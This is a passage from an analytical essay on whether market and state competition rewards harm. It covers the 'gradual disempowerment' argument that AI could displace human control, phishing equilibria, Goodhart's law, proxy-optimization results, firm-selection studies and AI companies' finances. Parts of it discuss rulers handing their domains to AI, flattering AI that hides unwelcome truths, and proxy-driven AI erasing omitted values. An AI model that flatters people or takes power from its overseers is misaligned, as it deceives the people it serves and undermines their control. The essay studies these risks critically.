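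Kulveit thinks this misdescribes how large institutions work. The person nominally in charge of a state or corporation often serves the institution more than it serves her. Britain, for example, collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say over them. Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to be built to serve the institution too. If government AIs serve the state in general, officials may end up approving decisions they did not make. If the AIs serve the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

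Davidson asked why leaders would not foresee this and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. The history of monarchy does not settle the matter, because English kings lost power partly through conflict with Parliament. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after a later conflict. One commenter observed that this looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than a gradual loss of influence.

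David Krueger, another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and then an AI takes over his domain. Rulers who refused would be weaker in the meantime and might not last long enough to benefit from their caution. Duvenaud added that truthful advice may not help much, since political leaders already choose bad advisers.

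Ordinary citizens would still have the vote, which *How to Count AIs* treats as their main protection against political disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how voting rights could survive but lose their value. In its account, institutions see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they bypass it whenever they can. People then get less practice at making decisions, until they lose the expertise to challenge the ones AI makes. The mechanism is plausible, but it assumes that nobody pays to preserve that expertise. A government could do so, as airlines do when they make pilots practise for emergencies that autopilots almost always avoid.

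Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. Suppose customers prefer AI that flatters them and avoids unpleasant truths. Companies that sell such AI grow, and their staff come to believe it is honest, so when disaster approaches, nobody has an adviser who will warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to questions they can't check.

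### Collusion and resistance

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but is far from convinced. He argues that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against her, but that this rarely happens, except to extreme criminals, because people do not collude enough. He predicts "checks and balances forever" and sees no reason to expect AIs in China and America to collude against humans, just as rich people in different countries do not collude much against the poor.

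But *Gradual Disempowerment* does not assume collusion. Tractors replaced farm horses because farmers competed with one another, without any conspiracy. A worker today is safe from a bad employer partly because another employer will hire her, and this protection disappears if nobody needs her labour. Cowen's conclusion therefore depends on his further expectation that ownership of AI will be decentralised and that much of it will stay in human hands. He points out that people were already copying the Chinese AI model DeepSeek for very little money. Cheap models may stop one company from controlling AI, but they do not guarantee an income to someone who owns no computers, land or shares.

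Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the trend but none that restrains it. People would interpret what was happening to them, form movements and fight over it, perhaps long before AI could replace them. Jedlička expects this conflict to change the course of events, and says it might stop or reverse the trend in some countries but not others.

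Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to become harder. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did, and automated surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow. Relying on the state to redistribute AI profits would also make people more dependent on it at a time when it needs them less. Even so, Jedlička has identified a real gap. Strikes are most effective while employers still need workers, so the argument itself implies that people would be strongest at the beginning, when a gradual change would also give them time to notice what was happening.

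### The cost of staying in charge

Duvenaud concedes that AI aligned with its designers' intentions might be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a loyal AI could help its owner find a way out of a destructive race. He thinks the outcome depends mainly on how hard it is for competitors to coordinate. People may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they may be disempowered even though they foresaw it.

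It also matters whether being careful sets a firm back once or every year. Suppose the careful firm in the earlier example loses 10% of its size once, while it makes sure its AI is loyal, and then grows as fast as its rival. It keeps about 47% of the market indefinitely, compared with 8% after fifty years if it gives up 5 percentage points of growth every year. Davidson's view fits the first case. He expects millions of AI researchers to work on alignment during the years that automation takes, so any remaining problems may not last. Krueger expects large trade-offs between safety and performance, which would let reckless firms win even after someone found a way to make AI safe. Neither estimates how much a firm would lose by being careful, and the disagreement is hard to settle without an estimate.

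*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first of the six steps instead. The argument assumes that today's institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct their own drift. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economies and states often harm people, but consider the overall record fairly good. If competition already rewards harm on a large scale, AI could make people worse off without taking anyone's job, by helping firms do what is already profitable.

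## The view that competition already rewards harming people

A firm can depend on its customers and still profit by treating them badly. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that free markets routinely lead firms to do this. They use "phishing", a term from internet fraud, for any method, legal or illegal, of getting people to do things that benefit the phisherman but not the target. A "phool" is anyone who falls for it, for example because emotion overrode common sense or because the seller's information was misleading.

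In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the idea to conversations about 25 years earlier with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman told him that psychologists see people as machines prone to error, while economics is about equilibrium, in which nobody leaves a profit untaken. If both are right, somebody will exploit any predictable error that is profitable to exploit.

*Angling for Dollars* (Strether, 2015), a sympathetic review, quotes the book's comparison with a supermarket. Checkout queues are almost equal in length because each shopper joins the shortest one. Similarly, investors look for unusually high profits, and some will find them by exploiting buyers' weaknesses. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium. Their first example is Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where people walking past can smell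 them. They write that if Cinnabon had not done this, another company would eventually have had a similar idea.

The economist Arnold Kling was unconvinced. In *Phools and Their Money*, he points out that nobody confuses an iced roll with kale salad, and that most people who smell the rolls keep walking. He wants an objective way to distinguish manipulating customers from giving them what they want, and he doesn't find one in Akerlof and Shiller's book. Their own test is whether people make decisions that no one could possibly want. That test is easy to apply to a pension saver who loses everything to a fraud, but hard to apply to someone who buys an iced roll.

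They reject revealed preference because people often choose what a "monkey on the shoulder" wants rather than what is good for them. This suggests that a better test is whether informed buyers are glad of the purchase some time later. Many people who bought a cinnamon roll would be, but a smoker who wishes she had never started would not.

### When decent firms have to follow

Kling also argues that if phishing were as pervasive as the book implies, people would do best to avoid trade altogether. He says that in practice decent firms mostly survive and the vast majority of transactions benefit both sides. He has a point, because the checkout comparison shows only that some firm will exploit a weakness. A salad bar can stay open next to Cinnabon for years. Decent firms have to do the same only when exploiting the weakness helps a rival take their customers.

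Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and an honest bank charges that much. A rival advertises an account for $60 and collects another $80 in overdraft charges from the half of its customers who don't expect them. Both banks take in an average of $100 per account, but the rival attracts new customers because its advertised price is much lower. If the honest bank pays to explain the overdraft charges to customers, it still loses them, because a customer who understands the charges does best by taking the $60 account and never going overdrawn. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson described this problem in 2006.

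The rival in this example makes no extra profit, because competition has turned the overdraft charges into a lower advertised price. Careless customers pay $140 and subsidise careful ones, who pay $60. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theory paper about firms that phish to survive, also finds that consumers may get some of the benefit. The customers who pay $140 are still harmed, and they may well be poorer than those they subsidise.

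Akerlof's most serious example is credit rating agencies, which rate how likely a borrower is to repay. He told the IMF that firms seeking a rating used to want an accurate one and would not take their business elsewhere if it was low. Once finance became more competitive, agencies that gave low ratings lost clients, while investors went on trusting the ratings. The agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities, and markets crashed when investors found out. More competition made the ratings worse because the agencies were competing for business from the sellers of securities, while it was the buyers who relied on the ratings.

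Kling doubts that this was deception. Many banks kept the mortgage securities they had created, which suggests they believed in them, and regulators had given the rating agencies their central role. This is a good objection to calling the crisis a swindle, but it matters less to an argument about selection, because an agency that sincerely believed its optimistic ratings would have won the same clients as one that didn't.

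### Trading everything else for an advantage

A year before the book came out, the blogger Scott Alexander made a more general argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which names a certain kind of competition after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Competitors want some advantage, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest die out. Once everyone left has made it, they are back where they started relative to one another but worse off in absolute terms, and the process repeats when someone finds another thing to sacrifice.

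One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month to run. With all the filters on, each farm makes $700. A farmer who switches his off makes $999 while the others make $699, so they copy him, and when all the filters are off nobody makes anything. Unlike the apple grower's pesticide, which hurt only the neighbours, the waste hurts the competitors themselves.

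Alexander applies the same reasoning to business in a passage quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*. He says some capitalists are greedy, but others face such intense competition that anyone who refused to do something bad would lose their place to someone willing to do it. In that case, replacing the managers would change very little.

He accepts that slack can postpone all this. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is more hopeful. It says that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness could triumph if they were only 95% selfish. We can test this with the fish farms. Switching off a filter gains a farmer $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $1 each. If he counts a dollar of theirs as worth 5 cents of his own, their combined loss matters to him only as much as losing about $50 himself, so he switches it off. He would have to count each dollar as worth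 about 30 cents to leave the filter running. A farmer who cared that much would make $300 a month less than one who didn't, so if profits decide which farms expand, caring farmers become rarer.

### Why targets drift from goals

Neither argument explains why what wins should differ from what people want. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

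John and colleagues open their paper with a 1902 campaign against rats in Hanoi. French officials, afraid of plague, paid for each dead rat, and when the corpses became a nuisance they paid one cent per tail instead. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had started rat farms. When officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than before.

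John and colleagues think this pressure appears whenever a measure has consequences for the people or firms it ranks and they can raise it in ways that do nothing for the goal. Those ways often seem to be easier than serving the goal, as breeding a rat in a cage is easier than catching one in a sewer. Nobody has to intend this, just as no scientist had to intend the spread of sloppy research methods.

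Economists have shown that an employer should reward a measure less strongly when it is easy to distort, which helps explain why so many firms pay a fixed wage instead of a bonus for each unit of output. A market has no employer who can make profit matter less, though taxes and rules can change what is profitable.

### How much the drift costs

A firm has 100 units of effort to divide between engagement, *e*, and benefit to its users, *h*. Engagement means recorded use, such as clicks and time spent. Welfare is √e + √h, so both matter, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Welfare is 14.1 with an even split, 14.0 with 64 units on engagement and 36 on benefit, and 10 with all 100 on engagement. Starting from the even split, moving the first unit from benefit to engagement lowers welfare by less than a thousandth of a point, while moving the last unit lowers it by almost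 a point, more than 1,300 times as much.

Pressure to raise engagement can even help at first. A firm that starts with 20 units of engagement and 80 of benefit has welfare of 13.4, which rises until the split is even and then falls. A study could therefore find that competing for engagement is good or bad for people, depending on whether it covers the early or later years.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a target that omits at least one of them. Resources are limited, so past some point getting more of one feature means having less of another. If the machine improves its target as far as possible, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could reduce that feature further and use the freed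 resources to improve the target.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each has a score, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The system's target includes only the first two. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to the first two, the total rises to 20, when every score is 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when the first two scores are 7.1 and the others are zero.

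Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under certain conditions, the total can fall without limit. The philosopher Sven Neth points out that this depends on how far the omitted features can fall. His *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case in which total value rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though the omitted feature drops to zero, because the starting point was wasteful. The same can happen to our firm. If it wastes so much effort that it achieves only 16 units of each, welfare is 8, and ruthless competition for engagement would raise it to 10.

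Neth replaces their condition with one that is easier to check. If something the target leaves out is above its minimum today, and every outcome with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the present, then pursuing the target far enough will leave people worse off than they are now. The condition holds for a firm that starts at the even split but not for the wasteful firm.

Both results concern a fixed target that leaves something out completely. In real markets, users' benefit usually has some effect on a firm's growth, because unhappy users sometimes leave. Suppose the firm's growth depends on √e + k√h, where *k* is how strongly growth responds to users' benefit. Growth responds as strongly as welfare does at k = 1, and not at all at k = 0. The table shows the split at which the firm grows fastest.

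| k | Engagement (e) | Benefit (h) | Welfare | Loss from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 64 | 36 | 14.0 | 1% |
| 0.33 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 11% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 29% |

A market can therefore be a fairly poor guide to welfare and still do little damage. Kling's decent firms would be near the top of the table, and Akerlof's rating agencies near the bottom. Kling complains that the book gives no way to predict which markets will be bad, but *k* at least suggests where to look. It should be low where buyers can't judge what they are getting, where someone else pays, or where leaving is difficult.

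### Conscience and the speed of drift

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the target regularly so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. Neth replies that this requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place. He suggests a more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse. A school or a ministry could follow this rule, but a firm that stops while its rivals continue is at a disadvantage, like the farmer who keeps his filter on.

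People's consciences may do more. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) simulates a group of typically 100 competitors, who might be laboratories or companies. Each works in a way that falls somewhere between serving the goal and serving only the measure, and each chooses how hard to work. They want to survive, but also get some satisfaction from doing the job well. In each round, those who score too low on the measure risk elimination, and copies of the winners, with small random changes, replace those eliminated.

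The population drifts towards the measure and settles at a point that depends on how much the measure reveals about the goal and how much competitors care about the goal for its own sake. More intense competition mainly makes the population reach that point sooner. It also discourages some talented competitors who work for the goal, and some of the losers contribute more to the goal than many winners do.

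This supports Nintil's optimism better than the fish farms do, because in Braganza's model caring about the goal permanently limits the drift. But every competitor in the model gets the same satisfaction from serving the goal, and newcomers inherit only a way of working. If they could also inherit indifference to the goal, selection could gradually eliminate concern for it, as it does among the fish farmers. Braganza also chose the strength of this motive rather than measuring it in real firms, so we can't use the simulation to predict how far any actual industry will drift.

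### Weak competition as the cause

If Braganza is right about speed, reducing competition would mostly delay the harm. The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gives nearly the opposite diagnosis for online platforms. In 2022 he coined the word "enshittification" for their decline. A platform first treats its users well to attract them. Once they find it hard to leave, it treats them worse to benefit advertisers and sellers. When those businesses also depend on it, it gives them worse terms too and keeps the gains for its owners.

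Facebook is one of Doctorow's main examples. Someone who dislikes it can delete her account in a minute, but her friends, family and support groups are still there, and they can't easily agree on where to go together. Doctorow blames companies that bought their rivals, regulators who let them, and laws that stop outsiders from building tools that would make leaving easier. He also thinks tech workers used to restrain their employers and lost that power when jobs became scarcer. In the table's terms, *k* is low because users stay even when they notice that the service has got worse, whereas in Akerlof and Shiller's account it is low because people don't notice, or can't resist.

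The two diagnoses lead to different predictions about a new rival. Imagine a dominant platform that puts 90 units of effort into engagement and 10 into benefit. If Doctorow is right, a newcomer that splits its effort 60 to 40 should win users as long as they can take their contacts with them, and the old platform should respond by treating people better. If users can't take their contacts, the newcomer fails despite being the better service. If phishing is the problem, a newcomer succeeds by splitting its effort 95 to 5, and the old platform copies it. Instagram and YouTube did introduce short-video feeds after TikTok became popular, though that alone doesn't show whether users were worse off.

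A law that made it easy to move between platforms would be a better test of the diagnoses, since it should raise welfare if users are trapped and could lower it if they are phools. The right diagnosis may also differ by feature. People notice when every third post is an advertisement, but they may not notice that they go to bed 20 minutes later since installing an app. A new rival could then force platforms to show fewer advertisements while users' sleep got worse.

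## What markets reward in practice: profit, growth or efficiency

All three views assume that markets select strongly. Defenders of competition assume that bad firms lose customers, Kulveit and colleagues assume that firms keeping people in charge fall behind, and Akerlof and Shiller assume that honest banks lose accounts to dishonest ones. In *Theories of market selection*, Fontanelli (2023) notes that in most economic models only the best firms still survive, although in real industries firms with very different productivity coexist for years.

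### Looking productive by charging more

Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to make it. Most datasets record a firm's revenue but not its prices, so researchers usually have to measure output in dollars. Suppose two concrete plants use identical inputs each day. One makes 100 cubic yards and sells them at $100 each. The other makes 90 but charges $120, because its nearest rival is fifty miles away. The first takes in $10,000 and the second $10,800, so the second looks 8% more productive even though it makes 10% less concrete.

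Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, got round this by choosing products so simple that a unit from one plant is much like a unit from another. They used 17,669 records from American manufacturing censuses between 1982 and 1997, each covering one plant in one year. The eleven products included bread, ice, plywood, petrol and ready-mixed concrete. Because the records gave physical quantities as well as revenue, the researchers could split measured productivity into two parts:

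log(revenue productivity) = log(physical productivity) + log(price)

Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, which suggests that they passed on some of their savings. When output was measured in dollars rather than physical units, the plants that looked productive tended to charge more.

Foster and colleagues also estimated the demand each plant faced, meaning how much it would sell at a given price. They couldn't infer this from price alone, because a high price may reflect either eager customers or high costs. They used physical efficiency to isolate the price differences that came from costs, and estimated how sales responded to those. They counted the remaining differences in sales, along with the effect of local incomes, as demand.

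About 20% of the plants closed in a typical five-year period. A plant one standard deviation above average in physical efficiency was 1.2 percentage points less likely to close, compared with 5.0 points for a plant one standard deviation above average in demand. Part of the gap arises because demand varies so widely. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand sold roughly three times as much as an average plant at the same price, so the demand measure is partly a measure of plant size.

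This fits the pro-market claim that customers decide which firms survive. Whether customers benefit depends on where the demand comes from, which Foster and colleagues could not establish. It might reflect location, small differences in quality or a lack of local rivals. High demand could mean that people prefer one bakery's bread, in which case selection for demand serves them. But it could also mean that builders have no alternative to a remote concrete plant, which survives by overcharging them.

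New plants were more efficient than established ones but charged less, so dollar figures hid much of their advantage. Efficiency in these industries rose by about 5.1% every five years. The replacement of closing plants by new ones contributed about 1.35 percentage points of that, compared with 0.9 points when measured in dollars. Most of the rest came from plants that stayed open and became more efficient.

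### Profit does little to predict growth

If markets select for profit, profitable firms should grow faster and last longer. Dosi and colleagues tested both predictions on their American start-ups from 2004. They compared each firm's profit per dollar of sales and value added per worker with its sector's average, then calculated how much of the variation in growth each measure explained. Profitability explained 1.4% of the variation among the 863 firms whose growth they studied. It would explain all of it in a market that followed the replicator equation exactly, with profitability as fitness.

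Productivity explained 19–21% of the variation in firms' growth, but this probably overstates selection. Nearly all of this came from changes in firms' productivity, which can be hard to separate from growth. A café that sells 30% more coffee with the same staff has both grown and become more productive, whichever caused the other. A firm's productivity relative to its rivals, which is what selection should reward, explained less than 1% of the variation. Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that growth may raise productivity and regard their estimates as an upper limit.

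Survival followed a similar pattern, except that the level of productivity mattered more than changes in it. Productivity explained about 6% of the variation in closures and profitability less than 1%. In any year, about 91% of the least productive fifth of firms survived, compared with 96% of the most productive fifth. Almost a third of the firms that closed were in the top two fifths for profitability. These closures were not necessarily all failures, since some owners may have left for something better. A start-up's state, industry and the year together explained far more of the variation in closures than its own performance did.

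Earlier studies of established manufacturers found that profit mattered slightly more. The table shows how much of the variation in firms' growth each measure explained.

| Firms | Productivity | Profitability |
|---|---|---|
| French and Italian manufacturers | About 5% | 3–5% |
| Chinese manufacturers | 15–20% | About 5% |
| French, German, British and American manufacturers | 14–19% | Not tested |
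| American start-ups | 19–21% | 1.4% |

The first row comes from Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, who looked for the step at which efficiency fails to lead to growth. Efficient firms tended to be more profitable, but profitable firms hardly grew faster than others, in annual figures or in averages over four or five years. The simple model of market shares assumed that every firm invests the same fraction λ of its profit in new capacity. In practice, some owners reinvest their profit and others spend it on themselves. Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that taxing profits may do less harm to growth than people often claim.

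Results for young firms elsewhere are mixed. The studies that Dosi and colleagues list include one that found profitable young firms in Sweden grew faster and one that found profitable young listed companies in South Korea grew more slowly.

The third row of the table comes from *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015), which also splits each industry's productivity growth into improvement within firms and the movement of workers towards more productive firms. In the median industry, this movement accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and slightly less than zero in Germany. Improvement within firms accounted for the rest. Selection was no stronger in the two countries with the more lightly regulated markets. Small and medium-sized firms seemed to face more of it than large ones.

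### Why selection may be stronger than it looks

These studies may compare firms that don't really compete. Fiat, Audi and Ferrari all make cars, but few buyers are choosing between a Fiat 500 and a Ferrari. A Fiat factory can produce less per worker, measured in euros, than a Ferrari factory and still beat every other maker of small cars. In their four-country study, Dosi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why changes in productivity predict growth better than levels do, since an improvement helps a firm against its closest rivals whatever its starting point. A study of German compact cars by Uwe Cantner and two colleagues, which compared individual models on price and quality, provides some support. At that finer scale, market shares did shift roughly as the replicator equation predicts.

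A weak annual effect can also add up to a strong one over decades. In the earlier example, careful firms grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than their rivals and fall from half of the market to 8% in fifty years. Among British manufacturers, annual growth rates have a standard deviation of about 40 points, so a 5-point gap between two halves of an industry would explain only about 0.4% of the variance in growth in any year, and a researcher could easily miss it.

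The careful firms' share falls to 8% only if the gap lasts. In Foster and colleagues' data, only about three-quarters to four-fifths of a plant's efficiency advantage remained a year later. If the 5-point gap shrank by a fifth every year, to 4 points and then 3.2, it would total only 25 points, and the careful firms would keep about 44% of the market. Ordinary advantages may fade like this as rivals catch up and managers change, but a rule that a person must approve every decision might hold a firm back as much in its twentieth year as in its first, or more as AI gets faster. The evidence on ordinary firms therefore gives only limited reassurance about gradual disempowerment, and the data cover too few decades to settle the matter.

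Regressions on growth and closure also miss selection that happens before a business opens. If an investor works out that a town can't support a third bakery, she doesn't open one, and no failed bakery appears in the statistics. Dosi and colleagues point out that in many standard models selection is "anticipated in the heads of the agents". Fontanelli describes firms in these models as behaving "as if" competition had already driven out those that make irrational choices.

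Imitation can also hide selection. If every supermarket installs self-checkouts in the same year, none gains market share from them, yet the practice has spread throughout the industry. Some of the improvement within firms in the four-country study may have spread this way, and some may be ordinary learning unrelated to rivals. Competition can therefore reward a harmful practice even if no firm fails. For example, a harmful way of choosing what to show people can spread to every platform through copying, even if no platform closes.

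Investors may also do much of the selecting, and they care about future profit. A firm that spends heavily on expansion may grow quickly while reporting a loss, because investors expect it to be profitable later. A rival with no prospects may report a healthy profit because it has stopped investing. Among such firms, current profit would predict growth poorly, or even negatively, although every investor was seeking profit.

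I find the replies about imitation and investors persuasive, but they defend the claim that selection is strong by changing what it selects for. Selection then favors what managers think works and what investors expect to be profitable, and both groups can be wrong for a long time.

### When investors decide who survives

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows how much a company's survival can depend on these expectations. Its revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. It lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Such a company would shrink in the simple model, where firms grow by reinvesting profit.

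It grew because investors supplied the difference. According to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), a report on a Russian trade site, OpenAI had just raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as the first part of a larger round. That is roughly enough to cover one quarter's adjusted operating loss. For a firm in this position, the condition for survival is:

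cash at the start + money raised ≥ losses

Profit can be negative for as long as the middle term is large enough.

OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, had revenue of about $17 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which is probably a fairer comparison with OpenAI's −109%. The companies count revenue differently, so their sales figures are not directly comparable, but accounting alone can't explain a gap of 120 points in profit margin. In November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1.4 trillion, only about 12% above OpenAI's. Investors valued the two companies almost equally, so current profit clearly didn't decide which of them could raise money.

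Investors presumably judged future profits from what they could observe, such as sales growth and the quality of the latest model. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus said new models drive its revenue and overlapping releases are inherent to staying at the frontier. If releases attract both customers and capital, selection rewards frequent releases, and a company that spends longer testing a model loses some of both. Anthropic also warned that models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

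This kind of selection can still benefit users for a while. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win market share, so investors paid for part of what its customers received. Much of the spending went on future models and computing capacity, so only part of the loss subsidized current users. What investors reward can also change once they want a return. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) notes that OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027 and expects its new advertising business to improve its margins. That could be the start of what Doctorow calls enshittification, though it is too early to say.

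### How much slack firms have

Foster and colleagues' model gives a way to measure slack. Let c be what a plant spends to make one unit and δ its demand advantage, meaning how much more customers would pay for its product than for an average one. The plant can stay open as long as

c − δ ≤ K

where K is a ceiling set by the market. Suppose K is $100 for a cubic yard of concrete. A plant with costs of $90 and a demand advantage of $15 scores $75, so it has $25 of slack. Its owner could spend up to that much per yard on dust filters that protect the neighbours. He could also spend it on a salary for an idle nephew, or lose it by running the plant badly. The plant survives in each case.

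In the model, the ceiling is lower and firms have less slack when customers see rival products as close substitutes and when a new firm can enter cheaply. AI developers' customers can often switch to a similar AI model, as OpenAI's price cuts suggest, but a newcomer needs billions of dollars to compete.

Bottazzi and colleagues think many firms have a good deal of slack. They describe markets as "selection landscapes" that are roughly flat over long stretches, so firms can differ in efficiency, pricing and ambition without much consequence. Buyers lack information, and many managers settle for good enough results instead of maximizing profit. This would explain why so many unproductive firms survive, though the regressions would give similar results if researchers had measured productivity badly or drawn market boundaries in the wrong places.

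### What Anthropic did with its slack

Anthropic has unusually large reserves. By thezvi's reading of its prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its founders also have a special class of share that will let them largely run the company, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says ordinary shareholders will have no say in how it is run. A founder who wanted to give up some profit for safety would therefore need little permission from investors, at least until the company needed to raise more money.

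In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a move that critics cited in a public statement against the company, according to a November report by The Next Web. We would expect this under strong selection, because a promise to stop while rivals continue is hard to keep. But on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A few weeks earlier, thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

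We can put a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47% in the third quarter. If the delay stopped all growth for six weeks and growth then resumed at that rate, the company would end up about 16% smaller than without the delay. Delaying one future model should cost less than this, unless customers leave for a rival's newer one. The company would also bear the cost once rather than every year, so it could occasionally repeat the delay and survive. The benefit may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

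The two decisions are compatible. In February Anthropic gave up a promise that might have forced it to stop for longer than it could sustain, and in November it chose a delay whose length it controlled. This suggests it could absorb a modest sacrifice, but doesn't show how large a sacrifice it could survive. Nobody yet knows whether it will lose customers because of the delay.

Anthropic also said in its prospectus that it expects "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. If so, safety would raise fitness and need no slack. But in the same document, Anthropic called the returns on safety spending unclear. Wang and Soni add that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety work in one sample week in July, and that it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

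Slack protects bad decisions as well as good ones. The control that allowed Anthropic's founders to delay training would also let them rush it. A trust is meant to represent the company's public mission, but it might not stop them, since thezvi reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. OpenAI's investors could fund an unprofitable product for years, whether it was useful or harmful.

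Because selection is weak, customers can't count on competition to remove a wasteful or dishonest firm quickly. But a decent firm may also last for decades beside a ruthless one, as Kling expects, and a company that keeps people in charge may have longer to prove that their judgement is worth its cost. In the Price equation, the covariance between welfare and growth could be small in many industries, and the transmission term, which covers changes within firms, could matter more. The four-country study found this pattern for productivity. Nobody has made the same calculation for welfare, but if the pattern holds, how well firms treat people depends less on which firms grow than on what their managers choose to do and whom they copy.

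## What rivalry between states rewards

States compete too, and no court can force a strong one to leave a weak one alone. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), compared states to firms in a market. A state that neglects its defences may lose land, influence or its independence, and others copy the armies and methods of whoever is winning. This rivalry rewards power relative to other states, and people's welfare affects the outcome only if it adds to that power or reduces it.

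Waltz also saw a limit to the comparison with firms, because many firms fail but few states disappear. A badly run country can lose wars for a century and still survive, so much of the selection that happens through bankruptcy in a market has to happen through copying and reform among states.

### Conquest, copying and reform

Charles Tilly gave war a larger role. He had earlier counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that rulers needed soldiers, food and money to win wars, and built tax offices and bureaucracies to get them. How rulers treated people depended on who held those resources, so similar pressure from war could reward force in one place and bargaining in another. Russia had few rich towns, so its rulers relied on landlords who controlled peasants by force. Dutch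 leaders had to bargain with merchants, who could refuse to lend.

War alone does not explain which kind of state won. Spruyt's *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994) compares territorial states such as France with city-states such as Venice and leagues of cities such as the Hansa, an association of northern European trading towns. In the late Middle Ages, both kinds of rival looked at least as strong as the territorial states. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland possessions had 60% more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England. By some estimates, Genoa could raise 40,000 soldiers in 1295, while the French standing army had about 14,000 a century and a half later.

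Spruyt thinks territorial states did better because they had a single ruler with clear authority inside clear borders. That ruler could standardise coins, weights and measures, which made trade cheaper, and could stop towns from enjoying the benefits of membership without contributing. He could also make promises to foreigners that his subjects had to keep, which the Hansa's negotiators could not do. Many of the Hansa's towns eventually left for the protection of territorial rulers, and no single military defeat ended the league. German princes copied the laws and administration of territorial states.

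Venice was weak partly because it treated its subjects badly. It held back some industries on its mainland so that they would not compete with its own. Subject towns called it "the city of three thousand tyrants" and often preferred a foreign invader. Treating its subjects better would probably have made Venice more powerful.

Spruyt also points out that dozens of tiny German states lasted into the nineteenth century, although their neighbours could easily have beaten them. He argues that they survived because other rulers recognised them as legitimate. If so, a state's survival depends partly on what governments agree to accept, which they can change.

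A threatened government can also reform before anyone conquers it. Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within twenty years a new government had announced compulsory schooling and conscription, both modelled on Western practice. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, in two hundred years of data, that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, apparently because their leaders worried about falling behind.

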